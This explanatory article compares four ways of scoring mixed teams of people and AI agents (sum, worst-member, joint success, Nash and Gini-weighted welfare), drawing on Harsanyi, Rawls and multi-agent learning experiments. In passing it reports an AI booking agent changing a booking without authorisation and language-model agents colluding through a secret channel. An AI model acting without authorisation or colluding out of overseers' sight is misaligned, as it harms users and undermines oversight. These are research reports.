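# Which aggregate score should judge a mixed team of humans and AI agents

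## The four scores and an example in which each picks a different winner

A mixed team consists of at least one person and at least one AI agent (software that takes its own actions towards a goal) working on the same task. Examples are a customer and an AI booking agent rebooking a flight together, or two pilots and an AI that suggests alternate airports in an emergency. Such a team can do well for some members and badly for others. For example, the agent may rebook the flight only after the customer has spent an afternoon correcting it. To judge such a team or compare ways of organising it, an evaluator needs an aggregate score, which is a rule for combining several outcomes into one verdict.

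An evaluator can score a mixed team by adding up the members' outcomes, by taking only the worst-off member's outcome, by checking only whether the team reached its goal, or by taking the total and reducing it when the members share it unequally. All four scores are simple enough to work out on paper. They agree for many teams, but they can also pick four different winners from the same four candidates.

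Most research on mixed human-AI teams concerns small ones. *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (Hughes and Habli, 2026) reviews 53 experimental papers, of which 34 studied one person with one AI. The next most common team, two people with one AI, appeared in 7. The paper defines a team as people and AI systems that depend on one another's work and pursue a shared goal, but notes that existing definitions make it hard to tell a teammate from a tool.

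### Episodes, member outcomes and what a score is for

An episode is one run of the task, from a starting state to an end. The term comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring it reward. In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017), agents gather apples on a shared map. Apples grow back faster when more of them remain nearby, and a patch stripped of apples stays bare. The episode ends after 1,000 steps, and the map resets. For an office team, an episode might be one support ticket or one working week. The choice matters because a design that wears people out over a week can look harmless when each ticket is scored separately.

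A member outcome is a number for how well the episode went for one member, counting reward, benefit or satisfaction, minus effort and cost. An AI agent's designer wrote the rule that sets its reward, so the designer can read the number exactly and change it at will. For a person, somebody has to measure the outcome. In laboratory games resembling the apple map, as Perolat and colleagues describe, experimenters paid participants in proportion to what they collected, which by design tied each person's outcome to the game score.

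Ordinary work has no such tie. *Measuring the collaboration, not the agent* (2026) measures the person's effort from a log of the session, counting each time an analyst rejects a proposal or reorders something by hand. Asking people instead has a weakness. *From Task Success to Productive Success* (2026) compared result quality with interaction cost, the effort a person spends on writing, reading and repairing while working with an AI agent. Across four tasks, people's subjective ratings did not consistently reflect the balance between the two.

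Before a mixed team starts work, a designer uses an aggregate score to choose how to set it up. *Negotiating Socially Optimal Allocations of Resources* (Endriss, Maudet and colleagues, 2006) uses the term welfare engineering for choosing a measure of collective welfare that suits the application, then designing the agents' behaviour to do well on it. During training, the score can become the objective. *Emergence of Fair Leaders via Mediators in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) formulates several such scores as quantities for the agents to maximise. Afterwards, the score serves as a report to whoever paid for the team or has to approve it. A score that misses something important probably does the most damage in training, because learning agents settle on whatever behaviour scores high, even if it is bad in ways the score doesn't measure.

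### One common reward or several

In some tasks every member receives the same reward, as when two robots carry a crate and each gets 1 point when it arrives. If this common reward is a positive number r, the sum for n members is n × r, the worst member has r, the product is rⁿ, and the shares are always equal. The design with the highest r is therefore best on all four scores. If the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, its average over many episodes is the success rate, and all four rules agree. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) gives this as the reason research on fully cooperative agents can state its objective without ambiguity.

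When rewards are individual, the scores can rank outcomes differently. Garrido-Merchán works through the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Mutual cooperation gives each player 3 and mutual defection gives each 1, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. The sum and the minimum both rank mutual cooperation first, but the sum ranks lone defection (0 + 5 = 5) above mutual defection (1 + 1 = 2), while the minimum ranks mutual defection (1) above lone defection (0). If mutual cooperation is out of reach, an evaluator has to decide which ranking to use.

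Members of a mixed team nearly always have individual rewards, even when the designer has specified a common one. Two pilots and an AI may all score 1 for a safe landing, but the pilots also had to put attention and effort into it. If we subtract that effort and attention from their scores, the pilots' outcomes differ from the AI's and from each other's.

### The formulas

Let x₁, x₂, …, xₙ stand for the outcomes of the n members, each averaged over many episodes.

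The sum is x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ. When the outcomes are rewards, *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (2018) calls this sum the collective return. Papers often divide it by episode length, which doesn't change the ranking if all episodes are equally long. Maximising the sum also maximises the average, as Endriss and colleagues observe, provided the team's size stays the same. Adding a member who ends up with 5 raises the sum but usually lowers the average.

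The worst-member score is min(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ), and choosing the design with the highest such score is called maximin. Two designs with the same minimum tie, even if their other outcomes differ. A refinement, leximin, breaks the tie by comparing the second-lowest outcomes, then the third-lowest, and so on.

Joint task success is the share of episodes in which the team reached its goal. It requires a success criterion fixed beforehand, but no outcomes for individual members. *HAS-Bench* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests for people and language-model agents working together, attaches such a criterion to every task. One task is to move a booking to the cheapest economy flights a day later. Working alone, the agent kept the passenger in business class and changed the booking without authorisation, and the run failed. Two other runs passed, one with the person as an equal partner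 and one with the person leading and the agent assisting. Joint task success counts these two runs as equal, although the second took 50% more turns of conversation.

A fairness-weighted score rises with the total and falls as the members share the total less equally. The best-known version is Nash welfare, the product of the members' shares, x₁ × x₂ × … × xₙ. Some authors instead use the geometric mean, which is the nth root of that product. *Multi-User Dueling Bandits* (2026) explains that both forms pick the same winner because taking a root preserves order. For a fixed total, the product is largest when all shares are equal. Two members with 50 each give 2,500, while 90 and 10 give 900.

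The other version starts from the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality:

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n × total)

G is the sum of the gaps between each pair of members, divided by n times the team's total. (The formula has a 2 because the double sum counts every pair twice.) One minus G is the equality index, in the form that Perolat and colleagues use. It equals 1 when all members get the same, however little that is. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) describes 0 as the value when one agent holds everything, but under the formula above the index is then 1/n, which is 0.33 in a team of three. In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026), the index fell from 0.937 to 0.670 in one game after language-model agents received a secret channel for colluding.

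The equality index alone can't judge a team, because three members with 1 point each get a perfect score. *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) therefore multiplies it by the total, giving total × (1 − G). For three members, this equals five thirds of the lowest outcome, plus the middle one, plus one third of the highest, so a point for the worst-off member counts five times as much as a point for the best-off. *Emergence of Fair Leaders via Mediators in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* includes a general formula of this type among its training objectives, with a separate weight for each rank. Equal weights give the sum, and putting all the weight on the lowest rank gives the worst-member score.

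Both fairness-weighted versions can fail when outcomes are zero or negative, which can easily happen once effort is subtracted from the benefit. A single zero makes the product zero, and two members at −10 and −20 give a product of +200 even though both outcomes are negative. The Gini coefficient divides by the total, so it loses its meaning when the total is zero or negative.

It also matters whether we average over episodes before or after computing the team's score. Suppose two members take turns, with one getting 100 and the other 0, then the reverse. The minimum and the product are both 0 in every episode. If we average each member's results first, each member has 50, so the minimum is 50 and the product is 2,500. The sum is 100 either way. The training objectives in *Emergence of Fair Leaders via Mediators in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* apply to each agent's expected return,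 which means averaging first, and the example below does the same. If one member is a person who has a terrible day every other day, an evaluator might reasonably prefer the harsher method of scoring each episode before averaging.

### Four designs, four winners

Suppose a firm has four possible designs for a team of two people and one AI agent. It tries each design over many episodes and records each member's average outcome, on a scale from 0 to 100, and how often the team reached its goal. The numbers here are invented, and we assume that 50 points mean the same for a person as for an AI agent, which is open to dispute. Bold type marks the best design on each score.

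| Design | Person A | Person B | AI agent | Sum | Worst member | Joint task success | Nash welfare (product) | Total × equality index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 10 | 80 | **180** | 10 | 70% | 72,000 | 127 |
| 2 | 45 | 45 | 45 | 135 | **45** | 60% | 91,125 | 135 |
| 3 | 70 | 40 | 60 | 170 | 40 | 65% | **168,000** | **150** |
| 4 | 50 | 20 | 50 | 120 | 20 | **90%** | 50,000 | 100 |

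An evaluator who adds up the outcomes chooses design 1, with 180. That total doesn't show that person B got 10, because three members at 60 each would produce the same sum. Design 1 leads design 3 by only ten points. Compared with design 3, person A and the AI agent gain 20 points each, and person B loses 30 of the 40 points they would otherwise have had. The sum would still be 180 if person B and the agent swapped outcomes, which matters to anyone who doubts that an agent's reward should count at all.

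Design 2 wins under maximin because no member's outcome falls below 45. The score doesn't reflect the outcomes of anyone but the worst-off member, so a team with outcomes of 45, 90 and 90 would score the same. Compared with design 3, person B gains 5 points, but person A loses 25 and the agent loses 15. The team also misses its goal in 40 out of 100 episodes, more often than under any other design.

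Nash welfare and the total multiplied by the equality index both rank design 3 first. Nash welfare is a product, so it responds to proportional changes. Moving from design 1 to design 3 leaves person A with 78% of the earlier outcome and the agent with 75%, but it quadruples person B's, and the product more than doubles, to 168,000. That number is not on a scale that any member of the team would recognise. Its cube root, about 55, is between 0 and 100, but it does not show that person B has only 40. The product also does not show that the team fails 35 times in 100. The ranking depends on where the scale starts. Adding 200 points to every outcome in the table keeps the gaps between members and between designs the same, but design 1 then has a higher product than design 3.

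Design 4 wins easily on joint task success, at 90%, but every member of the team does better under design 3: person A scores 70 instead of 50, person B 40 instead of 20, and the agent 60 instead of 50. *Network Allocation Games with Anonymous Preferences* (2026) sets out the sum, the minimum and the product alongside a weaker test, Pareto optimality, which an arrangement passes if no alternative makes someone better off and nobody worse off. Design 4 fails even this test on member outcomes, so the sum, the minimum and both fairness-weighted scores cannot rank it above design 3. This can happen when effort counts against a member's outcome, because constant double-checking may help the team reach its goal more often but leave everyone in it more tired. Whether 25 extra successes in every hundred episodes are worth the worse outcomes for members depends largely on people who do not appear in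 the table, such as the customers waiting for the result.

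## The case for adding up the members' rewards

The case for the sum comes from utilitarianism, the moral theory that the best outcome is the one with the greatest total well-being. Utilitarians hold that a benefit is worth the same whoever receives it. Suppose a new way of working gives one member 20 more points and another 10 fewer. A utilitarian would adopt it, because refusing would mean treating the second member's points as more than twice as valuable as the first member's.

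For a long time, utilitarians gave little argument for using a sum. Jeremy Bentham told his readers to sum an act's good and bad tendencies over everyone it affects. The philosopher Hilary Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, finds no attempt in his work to justify summing them rather than combining them in another way, and notes that John Stuart Mill was not even explicit that he meant a sum. The economist John Harsanyi supplied an argument in the 1950s.

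### Harsanyi's theorem

Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, derived the sum from choices under risk. He used expected utility theory, which assigns each outcome a number called its utility and values a gamble at the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' utilities. These utilities come from the gambles a person would accept. For example, a pilot's best outcome might have a utility of 1 and her worst a utility of 0. If she is indifferent between an ordinary flight and a gamble with a 70% chance of the best outcome and a 30% chance of the worst, the ordinary flight has a utility of 0.7.

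The theorem has three premises, which Greaves states roughly as follows:

1. Each member's ranking of gambles, from worse to better for that member, obeys expected utility theory.
2. The evaluator's overall ranking of gambles obeys it too.
3. If one gamble is at least as good as another for every member, the evaluator ranks it at least as high. If it is also better for someone, the evaluator ranks it higher. (This is a Pareto condition, applied to gambles.)

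The evaluator must therefore rank outcomes by a weighted sum of the members' utilities, a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ, with every weight above zero. Mongin (1994) gives Harsanyi's original version, which has a weaker third premise. It requires only that the evaluator be indifferent between two gambles when every member is. The result is still a weighted sum, but the weights can be zero or negative.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, give a proof that needs almost no mathematics. Two members, A and B, each have a worst outcome with a utility of 0, and we want to find the overall value of the joint outcome in which A gets a and B gets b. The proof compares two coin tosses. In the first, heads gives a to A and b to B, and tails gives both of them 0. In the second, heads gives a to A and 0 to B, and tails gives 0 to A and b to B. Each member has the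 same chances in both tosses, so by the third premise the evaluator must rank the tosses equally. The first toss is worth half the value of the joint outcome, and the second is worth half the sum of the values of A's gain alone and B's gain alone. The value of the joint outcome therefore equals that sum. When B stays at 0, the evaluator has to follow A's own ranking, which makes A's gain worth a times some fixed weight. The same holds for B's gain when A stays at 0.

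The proof also shows what an evaluator gives up by applying the worst-member score to utilities. Suppose a and b are both 1. If we take the minimum for each outcome and then average, the first toss scores 0.5 and the second scores 0, although neither member has any reason to prefer one toss to the other. If we average each member's utility first and then take the minimum, both tosses score 0.5, but this violates the second premise. Both outcomes of the second toss score 0, and under expected utility theory a gamble between two outcomes worth 0 is itself worth 0.

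Some critics think the premises are wrong. Tossing a coin for a benefit that only one member can have seems fairer than handing it to A, and the economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that an evaluator who obeys expected utility theory cannot say so. Others reject the third premise. Someone who cares about equality for its own sake may well prefer the first toss, which leaves nobody behind, to the second, which always leaves somebody behind. The theorem also takes the probabilities as given, but a pilot and an AI may disagree about how likely a runway is to be clear. Mongin and Pivato (2016) point out that Harsanyi's results do not extend well to Leonard Savage's theory, in which each person supplies their own probabilities.

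An evaluator who accepts all three premises still has to choose the weights. In the example with four designs, design 1 gave person A, person B and the AI agent 90, 10 and 80, and design 3 gave them 70, 40 and 60. If we treat those numbers as utilities and weight them equally, design 1 wins by 180 to 170. If person B's points count for more than 1⅓ times as much as the others', design 3 wins. The theorem is compatible with either choice, because the unit of each member's utility scale is arbitrary. To get equal weights, Gustafsson and Kowalczyk add a principle of impartiality, under which two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of well-being. That principle makes sense only if we can compare one member's level with another's, and whether we can is a separate dispute.

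Harsanyi's second argument may be easier to accept. Someone chooses a design without knowing which member of the team they will be, with an equal chance of being each. If the numbers are utilities on a common scale, design 1 offers an average of 60 and design 3 about 57, so a rational chooser takes design 1. In a mixed team, however, the chooser has a one-in-three chance of being the AI agent, and it is unclear what that would be like, or whether it would be like anything.

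### What do the numbers measure?

The best-known objection is that Harsanyi's theorem, though correct, doesn't support utilitarianism. The economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark pointed out that Harsanyi's utilities describe which gambles are better for a person, while utilitarians wanted to add up well-being. The two measures might rank outcomes identically but differ in the size of the gaps between them. Suppose that utility is the square root of well-being. Two members with 5 units of well-being each then have a total utility of about 4.5, while members with 10 and 0 have about 3.2. Adding utilities favours the equal split, although total well-being is 10 either way. Philosophers call this prioritarianism, the view that gains for people who are badly off deserve extra weight. Harsanyi's theorem is as compatible with prioritarianism as with utilitarianism.

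Harsanyi was not persuaded, and in a passage that Greaves quotes, he complained that Sen's terminology amounted to "carefully disguising the fact that we are utilitarians". Greaves sides with him, arguing that the word "well-being" had no settled scale before decision theory. People could say that one life went better than another, but they had no agreed way to give meaning to "twice as much better". If that is right, Harsanyi was proposing a way to make a vague quantity precise, rather than confusing utility with an existing one. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2016) defend the theorem differently. They start from a utilitarian ranking of outcomes without risk and assume that it can be extended to gambles in a way that meets Harsanyi's conditions. The theorem's sum is then a weighted version of the utilitarian one. This defence is less helpful to an evaluator who has no such ranking to start from.

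This objection matters in practice for a mixed team, because the agents' rewards may behave like utilities in Harsanyi's sense when the people's satisfaction ratings do not. A learning agent that maximises its expected reward treats a 50% chance of 100 points as equal to a certain 50, as Harsanyi's theorem requires. To test whether an analyst's ratings work the same way, an evaluator could ask whether she prefers a week she rated 50 or a coin toss between a week she rated 20 and one she rated 80. If she prefers either one, her ratings are not utilities, and the theorem does not justify including them in a sum.

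### Why multi-agent learning adopted the sum

Researchers in multi-agent reinforcement learning had a more practical reason to use the sum. Many of their test games are social dilemmas, in which each agent gains by acting selfishly but the group earns more if everyone cooperates. One is Harvest, a version of the apple map described earlier. Another is Cleanup, in which apples stop growing when waste fills a river, and an agent that cleans the river earns nothing for it. *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* explains that the collective return in such games clearly shows how well the agents have learned to cooperate. Even the agents that others exploit earn more than they would if more agents were selfish, so a rising total would normally mean that every agent is better off.

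The games also avoid the problem of how to weight each agent's rewards, because an apple is worth 1 point to every agent. A single total makes studies easy to compare. The same paper compared its best Cleanup result, 392, with 275 from earlier work. *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning* (McKee, Gemp and colleagues, 2020) calls collective return the field's traditional measure of social outcomes, but also explains what is wrong with it.

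### Totals that rose while some members got nothing

In some Harvest runs of the 2018 study of social influence, one of the five agents never learned to collect apples. The total reward went up because the apples grew back more easily with one fewer agent picking them. The experimenters discarded these runs, as earlier researchers had done. They also reported the total multiplied by the equality index, and the agents trained to influence one another still scored higher. Similarly, if several people in an office share an AI agent and one of them finds it so frustrating that they stop using it, everyone else could get faster service.

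The researchers also trained agents on the sum by giving each agent its own reward plus a share of everyone else's. The totals rose in both games, but in Cleanup every solution that scored more than 20 points left at least one agent with a return of zero or less.

McKee and colleagues found the same pattern in agents with built-in preferences about how the group shares its reward. They trained populations of 30 agents, drawing five at a time to play. Some populations were purely selfish, some preferred an even balance between their own reward and the others' average, and some were altruists that preferred the reward to go to others. In HarvestPatch, a variant of Harvest, the altruists had by far the highest total reward.

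| Population in HarvestPatch | Collective return | Equality index | Product of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 588 | 0.90 | 529 |
| Wanting an even balance | 666 | 0.97 | 646 |
| Altruistic | 1,553 | 0.29 | 450 |
| Mixed, mostly altruistic | 1,168 | 0.76 | 888 |

The last column is only approximate because it multiplies the two averages, but the altruists rank last in it. Since every altruist wanted the others to have the apples, most of them held back and a few specialised in eating. The mixed population, in which the strength of this preference varied from agent to agent, collected a quarter less in total than the altruists but shared it far more evenly. In Cleanup, the mostly altruistic mixed population had both the highest total (1,939) and the highest equality index (0.87), so an evaluator who looked only at the sum would have made a good choice.

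To fix this, McKee and colleagues used the median return, which is the return of the member in the middle. The median suits a population of 30 much better than a mixed team. In a team of three, it does not depend on how little the worst-off member gets. Design 1, with 90, 10 and 80, has a median of 80 and would score higher than every other design in the earlier example. In a team of two, the median is half the sum.

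### The same runs under three scores

*Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, October 2026) reports the total return, the lowest member's return and Nash welfare for the same training runs. The study tested whether AI agents, with no humans among the players, can learn to cooperate without seeing one another's rewards. Benevolent agents gained when the others' average rose, and inequality-averse agents lost out when they were ahead of the others or behind them. A third kind weighed its own outcome and the others' in a fixed ratio. Some agents of each kind could read the others' true rewards. The rest estimated them by watching what the others did and working out what they themselves would have earned in the others' place.

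The researchers tuned each type of agent on three seeds (a seed sets the random events of a training run), then trained it from scratch on eight others. The results below are averages over those eight. For each run, they averaged every agent's return over many episodes before computing any score, so the lowest return and Nash welfare reflect any turn-taking.

#### Clean Up

These are the results for five agents in Clean Up, the river game, in order of total:

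| Type of agent | Total | Lowest return | Nash welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolent, true rewards | 1,530 | 0 | 70 |
| Benevolent, estimates added to the reward | 1,512 | 0 | 85 |
| Fixed ratio, true rewards | 1,405 | 5 | 65 |
| Inequality-averse, estimates added to the reward | 1,353 | 251 | 270 |
| Benevolent, estimates used in the learning update | 1,286 | 83 | 214 |
| Fixed ratio, estimates used in the learning update | 1,205 | 84 | 210 |
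| Inequality-averse, true rewards | 964 | 96 | 178 |
| Selfish | 248 | 5 | 37 |

An evaluator using the total would choose the group in the first row. In that group, the two poorest agents did 96% of the cleaning, and the poorest ate nothing throughout training. The richest ate a third of the apples and cleaned almost nothing. In the fourth row, every agent ate about a fifth of the apples. The two poorest did 51% of the cleaning, compared with 40% if the work were split equally, and the poorest earned 251, close to the group's average of 270.

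The much more equal group produced 177 fewer apples than the first group, a drop of 12%. The 95% confidence interval around the first group's 1,530 is 289 apples either way, so the eight runs don't establish that the first group produces more. But the difference between 0 and 251 for the poorest agent is far larger than the variation between runs.

Inequality-averse agents did better with estimates than with true rewards. Mohamed and colleagues think the true rewards misled them. An agent that has just eaten an apple appears to be far ahead of one that is cleaning, even though the cleaner will soon have apples too. Agents averse to being ahead therefore stop eating. The agents in the fourth row also forecast what the others were about to earn, which removes most of the apparent gap. The researchers did not test this explanation directly.

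The total separated bad groups from decent ones well. Across all the five-agent settings the researchers tried, total and Nash welfare mostly rose together up to about 1,000 apples, because nobody ate if no apples were produced. Above that level, the settings split into two branches, one where both scores kept rising and one where the total rose but some agents were left with very little. The total is therefore least reliable for choosing among the most productive teams, which is where an evaluator is most likely to use it.

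The split also appeared with three agents, a number closer to the size of most mixed teams. The group with the highest total, 1,010, had returns of 585, 425 and 0. Another group had a total of 768, with returns of 335, 260 and 173.

#### Commons Harvest

Commons Harvest is another version of the apple map, with seven agents. Selfish agents collected 211 apples in total, and the poorest got about 28. Benevolent agents with access to true rewards collected 657, but one agent took about 560 of those, leaving the other six an average of about 16 each. The total tripled, but those six averaged less than the poorest selfish agent.

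The highest total reward in this game, 744, came from agents that weighed their own and others' rewards in a fixed ratio, and their poorest member got 3. Benevolent agents using estimates had a total of 416, and their poorest member got about 8. The benevolent group's Nash welfare was 36, compared with 6 for the group that totaled 657 and 30 for the selfish group.

These results do not show that fairness scores detect cooperation. The highest Nash welfare (42) and the highest return for the poorest agent (31) both came from a control group whose agents ignored one another. Mohamed and colleagues also warn that choosing settings by Nash welfare sometimes made the agents equal by cutting production. In one case the total fell from 271 to 209, about what selfish agents collect. They call this the failure mode of Nash welfare and conclude that neither Nash welfare nor the total is enough alone.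 But the poorest agent in that case went from less than 1 apple to 27, so whether the result counts as a failure depends on what the evaluator wanted.

#### Escape Room

In Escape Room with five agents, three have to pull a lever at the same moment to open a door. Each agent that pulls loses 1 point, and each agent waiting at the door gets 10, so the best possible total is 2 × 10 − 3 = 17. Several types of agent reached it, with the same two agents leaving and the same three pulling the lever in every episode. If the agents took equal turns in each role, the total would still be 17, but each agent would average 3.4 points instead of two getting 10 and three losing 1.

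The researchers then gave each agent a record of how everyone had done in past episodes, and reduced the value of further gains for agents that had been ahead. As a result, every agent left the room in at least a quarter of the episodes, and the poorest agent's average rose from −1 to about 1.3. But the total fell to 13, roughly a quarter below the best possible, so an evaluator using the sum would have rejected the change.

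The loss came from poor coordination, because the agents had no way to agree whose turn it was. Each agent pulled the lever at the first step about 35% of the time, independently of the others, so exactly three pulled together in only 18% of episodes. Letting the agents see their own standing did not help much, and neither did replacing their estimates with one accurate, shared record. People who can talk to each other, or to an AI agent, might well do better.

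#### How far the results reach

The pattern in Clean Up held when the agents could see only part of the map. Benevolent agents with true rewards and a memory of past steps collected 2,196 apples and again left their poorest member with nothing. Those using estimates collected 1,725 and had the highest Nash welfare of any group. The advantage of estimates had one exception, in Commons Harvest. When the researchers doubled the training time for agents with memory, benevolent agents with true rewards kept improving on both total and Nash welfare, and under one setting their poorest member ended up better off than in any group that used estimates.

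In another variation, an apple was worth 2 points to two of the five agents in Clean Up and 1 point to the rest. To maximise the sum, the other three should do as much of the cleaning as possible and leave the apples to those two. No group learned to do this, even when agents could see the true rewards. The two agents ate about as many apples as the others and finished with about twice the return.

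The experiments show that learning agents can settle by themselves into arrangements that leave a member at zero, and that these arrangements can have the best totals. The games had no people in them, so they don't measure how often this happens in mixed teams. An agent that cleaned the river lost only the apples it could have collected. A person would also find the work tiring, and subtracting that effort would put the cleaners below zero.

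### Can the gains be shared out afterwards?

Defenders of the sum can reply that production and distribution are separate problems, so a team can first make the total as large as possible and then divide it fairly. The 1,530 apples from Clean Up would give five agents 306 each, more than the 270 that the most equal group averaged. In Commons Harvest, dividing 657 apples equally would give each of the seven agents about 94, three times what selfish agents get. This reply is strong if the gains can be moved between members without loss.

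In a mixed team, part of the total usually can't be transferred between members. Under design 1, the AI agent has 80 of the 180 points, and person B has no use for an agent's reward. The two people have the other 100 points, or 50 each if they share equally. Under design 3 they have 110, or 55 each. If only the people can share, design 3 is therefore better for both of them, even though its total is lower. The calculation changes if the agent's reward represents something the firm can pay out, such as revenue. Money can also compensate a person for tiring work, but somebody has to find out how much is enough.

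Sharing rewards may also change the total. McKee and colleagues describe a known problem in groups with strongly shared rewards, where some agents neglect their own task and work only for the common reward. An evaluator therefore cannot assume that a total measured without sharing would stay the same once the team shares. Redistributing gains already earned does not change their sum, so the sum cannot show whether the team shared them.

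### Does a proper utility scale already favour the worse off?

A second reply is that examples like these add up returns when they should add up utility. The five-hundredth apple is worth less to its owner than the first, and a true utility scale would reflect that. If we take the square root of each return as a rough stand-in for utility, the three agents in Clean Up with returns of 585, 425 and 0 total about 45. Those with 335, 260 and 173 total about 48, so the more equal group now scores higher. The same conversion puts design 3 first in the four-design example, with 22.4 against 21.6 for design 1.

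This reply is correct as far as it goes, but we chose the square root ourselves. An agent in these games earns 1 point for every apple, including the five-hundredth, and learns from those points, so its own scale has no diminishing returns. For a person, the evaluator would have to discover the right curve, which under Harsanyi's approach depends on which gambles are good for that person. According to Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, this implies that if it is reasonable to avoid risks with one's own well-being, the theorem requires the evaluator to give priority to the worse off, to exactly the same degree. If it is reasonable to be neutral towards such risks, the evaluator must also be neutral about inequality in well-being.

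Many people would not accept that link. A person might be willing to toss a coin between a very good week and a very bad one, and still object to a team in which one colleague always has the good weeks and another always has the bad ones. Diminishing returns explain why taking apples from the richest agent does it little harm, but they are no reason to prefer two members at 50 to one at 90 and one at 10 when the numbers already measure well-being correctly.

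## The case for judging by the worst-off member

The philosopher John Rawls gave a reason for looking first at the worst-off that doesn't depend on diminishing returns. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he imagined people choosing the basic rules of their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own wealth, talents or position. Unlike Harsanyi's chooser, who had an equal chance of being each member, Rawls's choosers were given no probabilities, and he argued that they would refuse to gamble.

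He thought they would choose principles that rank equal basic liberties first, fair equality of opportunity second, and the difference principle third. The difference principle allows social and economic inequalities only if they bring the greatest benefit to the least advantaged. Higher pay for surgeons, for example, is just if the poorest do better with it than they would under any other arrangement.

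### How the principle became a score

Rawls's argument from the veil of ignorance uses the maximin rule, under which a chooser takes the option whose worst result is best. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*, he thought the rule was rational only when the chooser has little or no basis for estimating probabilities, cares relatively little about gains above the guaranteed minimum, and could not accept the worst results of the other options. Rawls later said that the condition about probabilities mattered least. The choice of a society's basic rules is permanent, and a bad result could mean losing the freedom to practise one's religion.

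A work team fits these conditions badly. Someone choosing among the four designs in the earlier example, without knowing which of the three members they will be, can assume a one-in-three chance of being each. The firm can change the design next month, and most people would care about getting 70 points instead of 45. Person B's 10 points under design 1 might be unacceptable, but the lowest outcome under design 3 is 40, which is not much worse than the 45 everyone gets under design 2. The argument therefore gives a reason to reject design 1, but hardly any to prefer design 2 to design 3.

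Rawls did not want the difference principle to depend on this rule. In *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion* (1974), he called the standard of fairness and the rule for choosing under uncertainty "two very different things". He later argued for the principle from reciprocity, the idea that everyone should gain from cooperating. Otsuka (2025), in *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle*, explains that this argument starts from an equal division of income and wealth. Those who end up with more must not gain at the expense of those with less.

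If we take design 2 as the equal starting point, person B can object to design 3, under which B loses 5 points and the other two gain 40 between them. Person A may reply that 40 points are worth far more than 5. Under the reciprocity argument, this reply fails because B gets nothing in return. If A could give B something worth 5 points, B would have no complaint.

Rawls measured advantage by income, wealth and other means that are useful for almost any plan of life. Economists replaced these with utility, which turned his principle into the worst-member score. Multi-agent systems researchers also use this score, usually calling it egalitarian social welfare. Endriss and colleagues think it suits agents sharing an observation satellite that their owners paid for jointly, because each owner expects a fair share. They see little use for it in online trading, where agents have few commitments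 to one another.

### Leximin and Hammond's equity condition

The worst-member score (maximin) rates a team at 45, 45 and 45 the same as one at 45, 90 and 90, although the second is better for two members and worse for nobody. Leximin, the tie-breaking version, ranks the second team higher. Sen, in *Welfare Inequalities and Rawlsian Axiomatics*, notes that maximin can violate the Pareto principle in this way and leximin does not.

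Leximin rests on the economist Peter Hammond's equity condition, which covers changes that affect only two members, one of whom is worse off than the other both before and after. Under this condition, if the worse-off member gains and the better-off member loses, the change never counts as making the team worse, however small the gain and however large the loss. For example, moving two members from 10 and 100 to 11 and 12 does not count as making the team worse, although one gains 1 point and the other loses 88. *A characterization of maximin* (Bosmans and Ooghe, 2013) restates Hammond's 1976 theorem that leximin is the only rule that satisfies this condition and two others. The other two are that it makes no difference which member has which outcome, and that a change is an improvement if it helps someone and harms nobody.

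The condition mentions only two members, but repeated use extends it to the whole team. Suppose three members have scores of 10, 100 and 100. Raising the first to 10.5 and cutting the second to 12 satisfies the condition. Then raising the first to 11 and cutting the third to 12 also satisfies it. The scores are now 11, 12 and 12, so the worst-member score has risen by one point while the total has fallen from 210 to 35. *Equity in Two Person Situations* (Hammond, 1979) proves a general version: under certain assumptions, a society that settles every conflict between two people equitably must settle all its choices in the same way.

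Sen considers this step from two people to many the least acceptable part of leximin. He finds it reasonable to side with the worse-off of two people when nobody can measure how much each would gain or lose, but he doubts that siding with one person against the rest of a population of a billion makes sense. His objection does not apply to most of the mixed teams that researchers have studied, because they have one person and one AI. It would apply to one person working with fifty agents, if the agents' outcomes count.

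Helping the worst-off member can also make a team less equal. Bosmans and Ooghe compare two groups of four people, one with outcomes of 10, 100, 1,000 and 1,000 and the other with 11, 11, 1,000 and 1,000. The worst-member score is higher for the second group, but that group's equality index is lower, at 0.51 compared with 0.54.

Leximin can also be defended without relying on Rawls. Suppose an evaluator can tell which members are worse off but not by how much, perhaps because they only have interviews about who had the harder week. *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice* (d'Aspremont and Gevers, 1977) adds some standard assumptions, including that members whom a choice does not affect should have no influence on it. It proves that in a conflict between two members, the evaluator must either always side with the worse-off or always side with the better-off, because any compromise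 would require comparing the sizes of gains and losses. Few people would want always to side with the better-off, which leaves leximin. The paper also describes leximin as a kind of dictatorship by whoever is in the lowest position.

### Harsanyi's objection, and whether a team is too small

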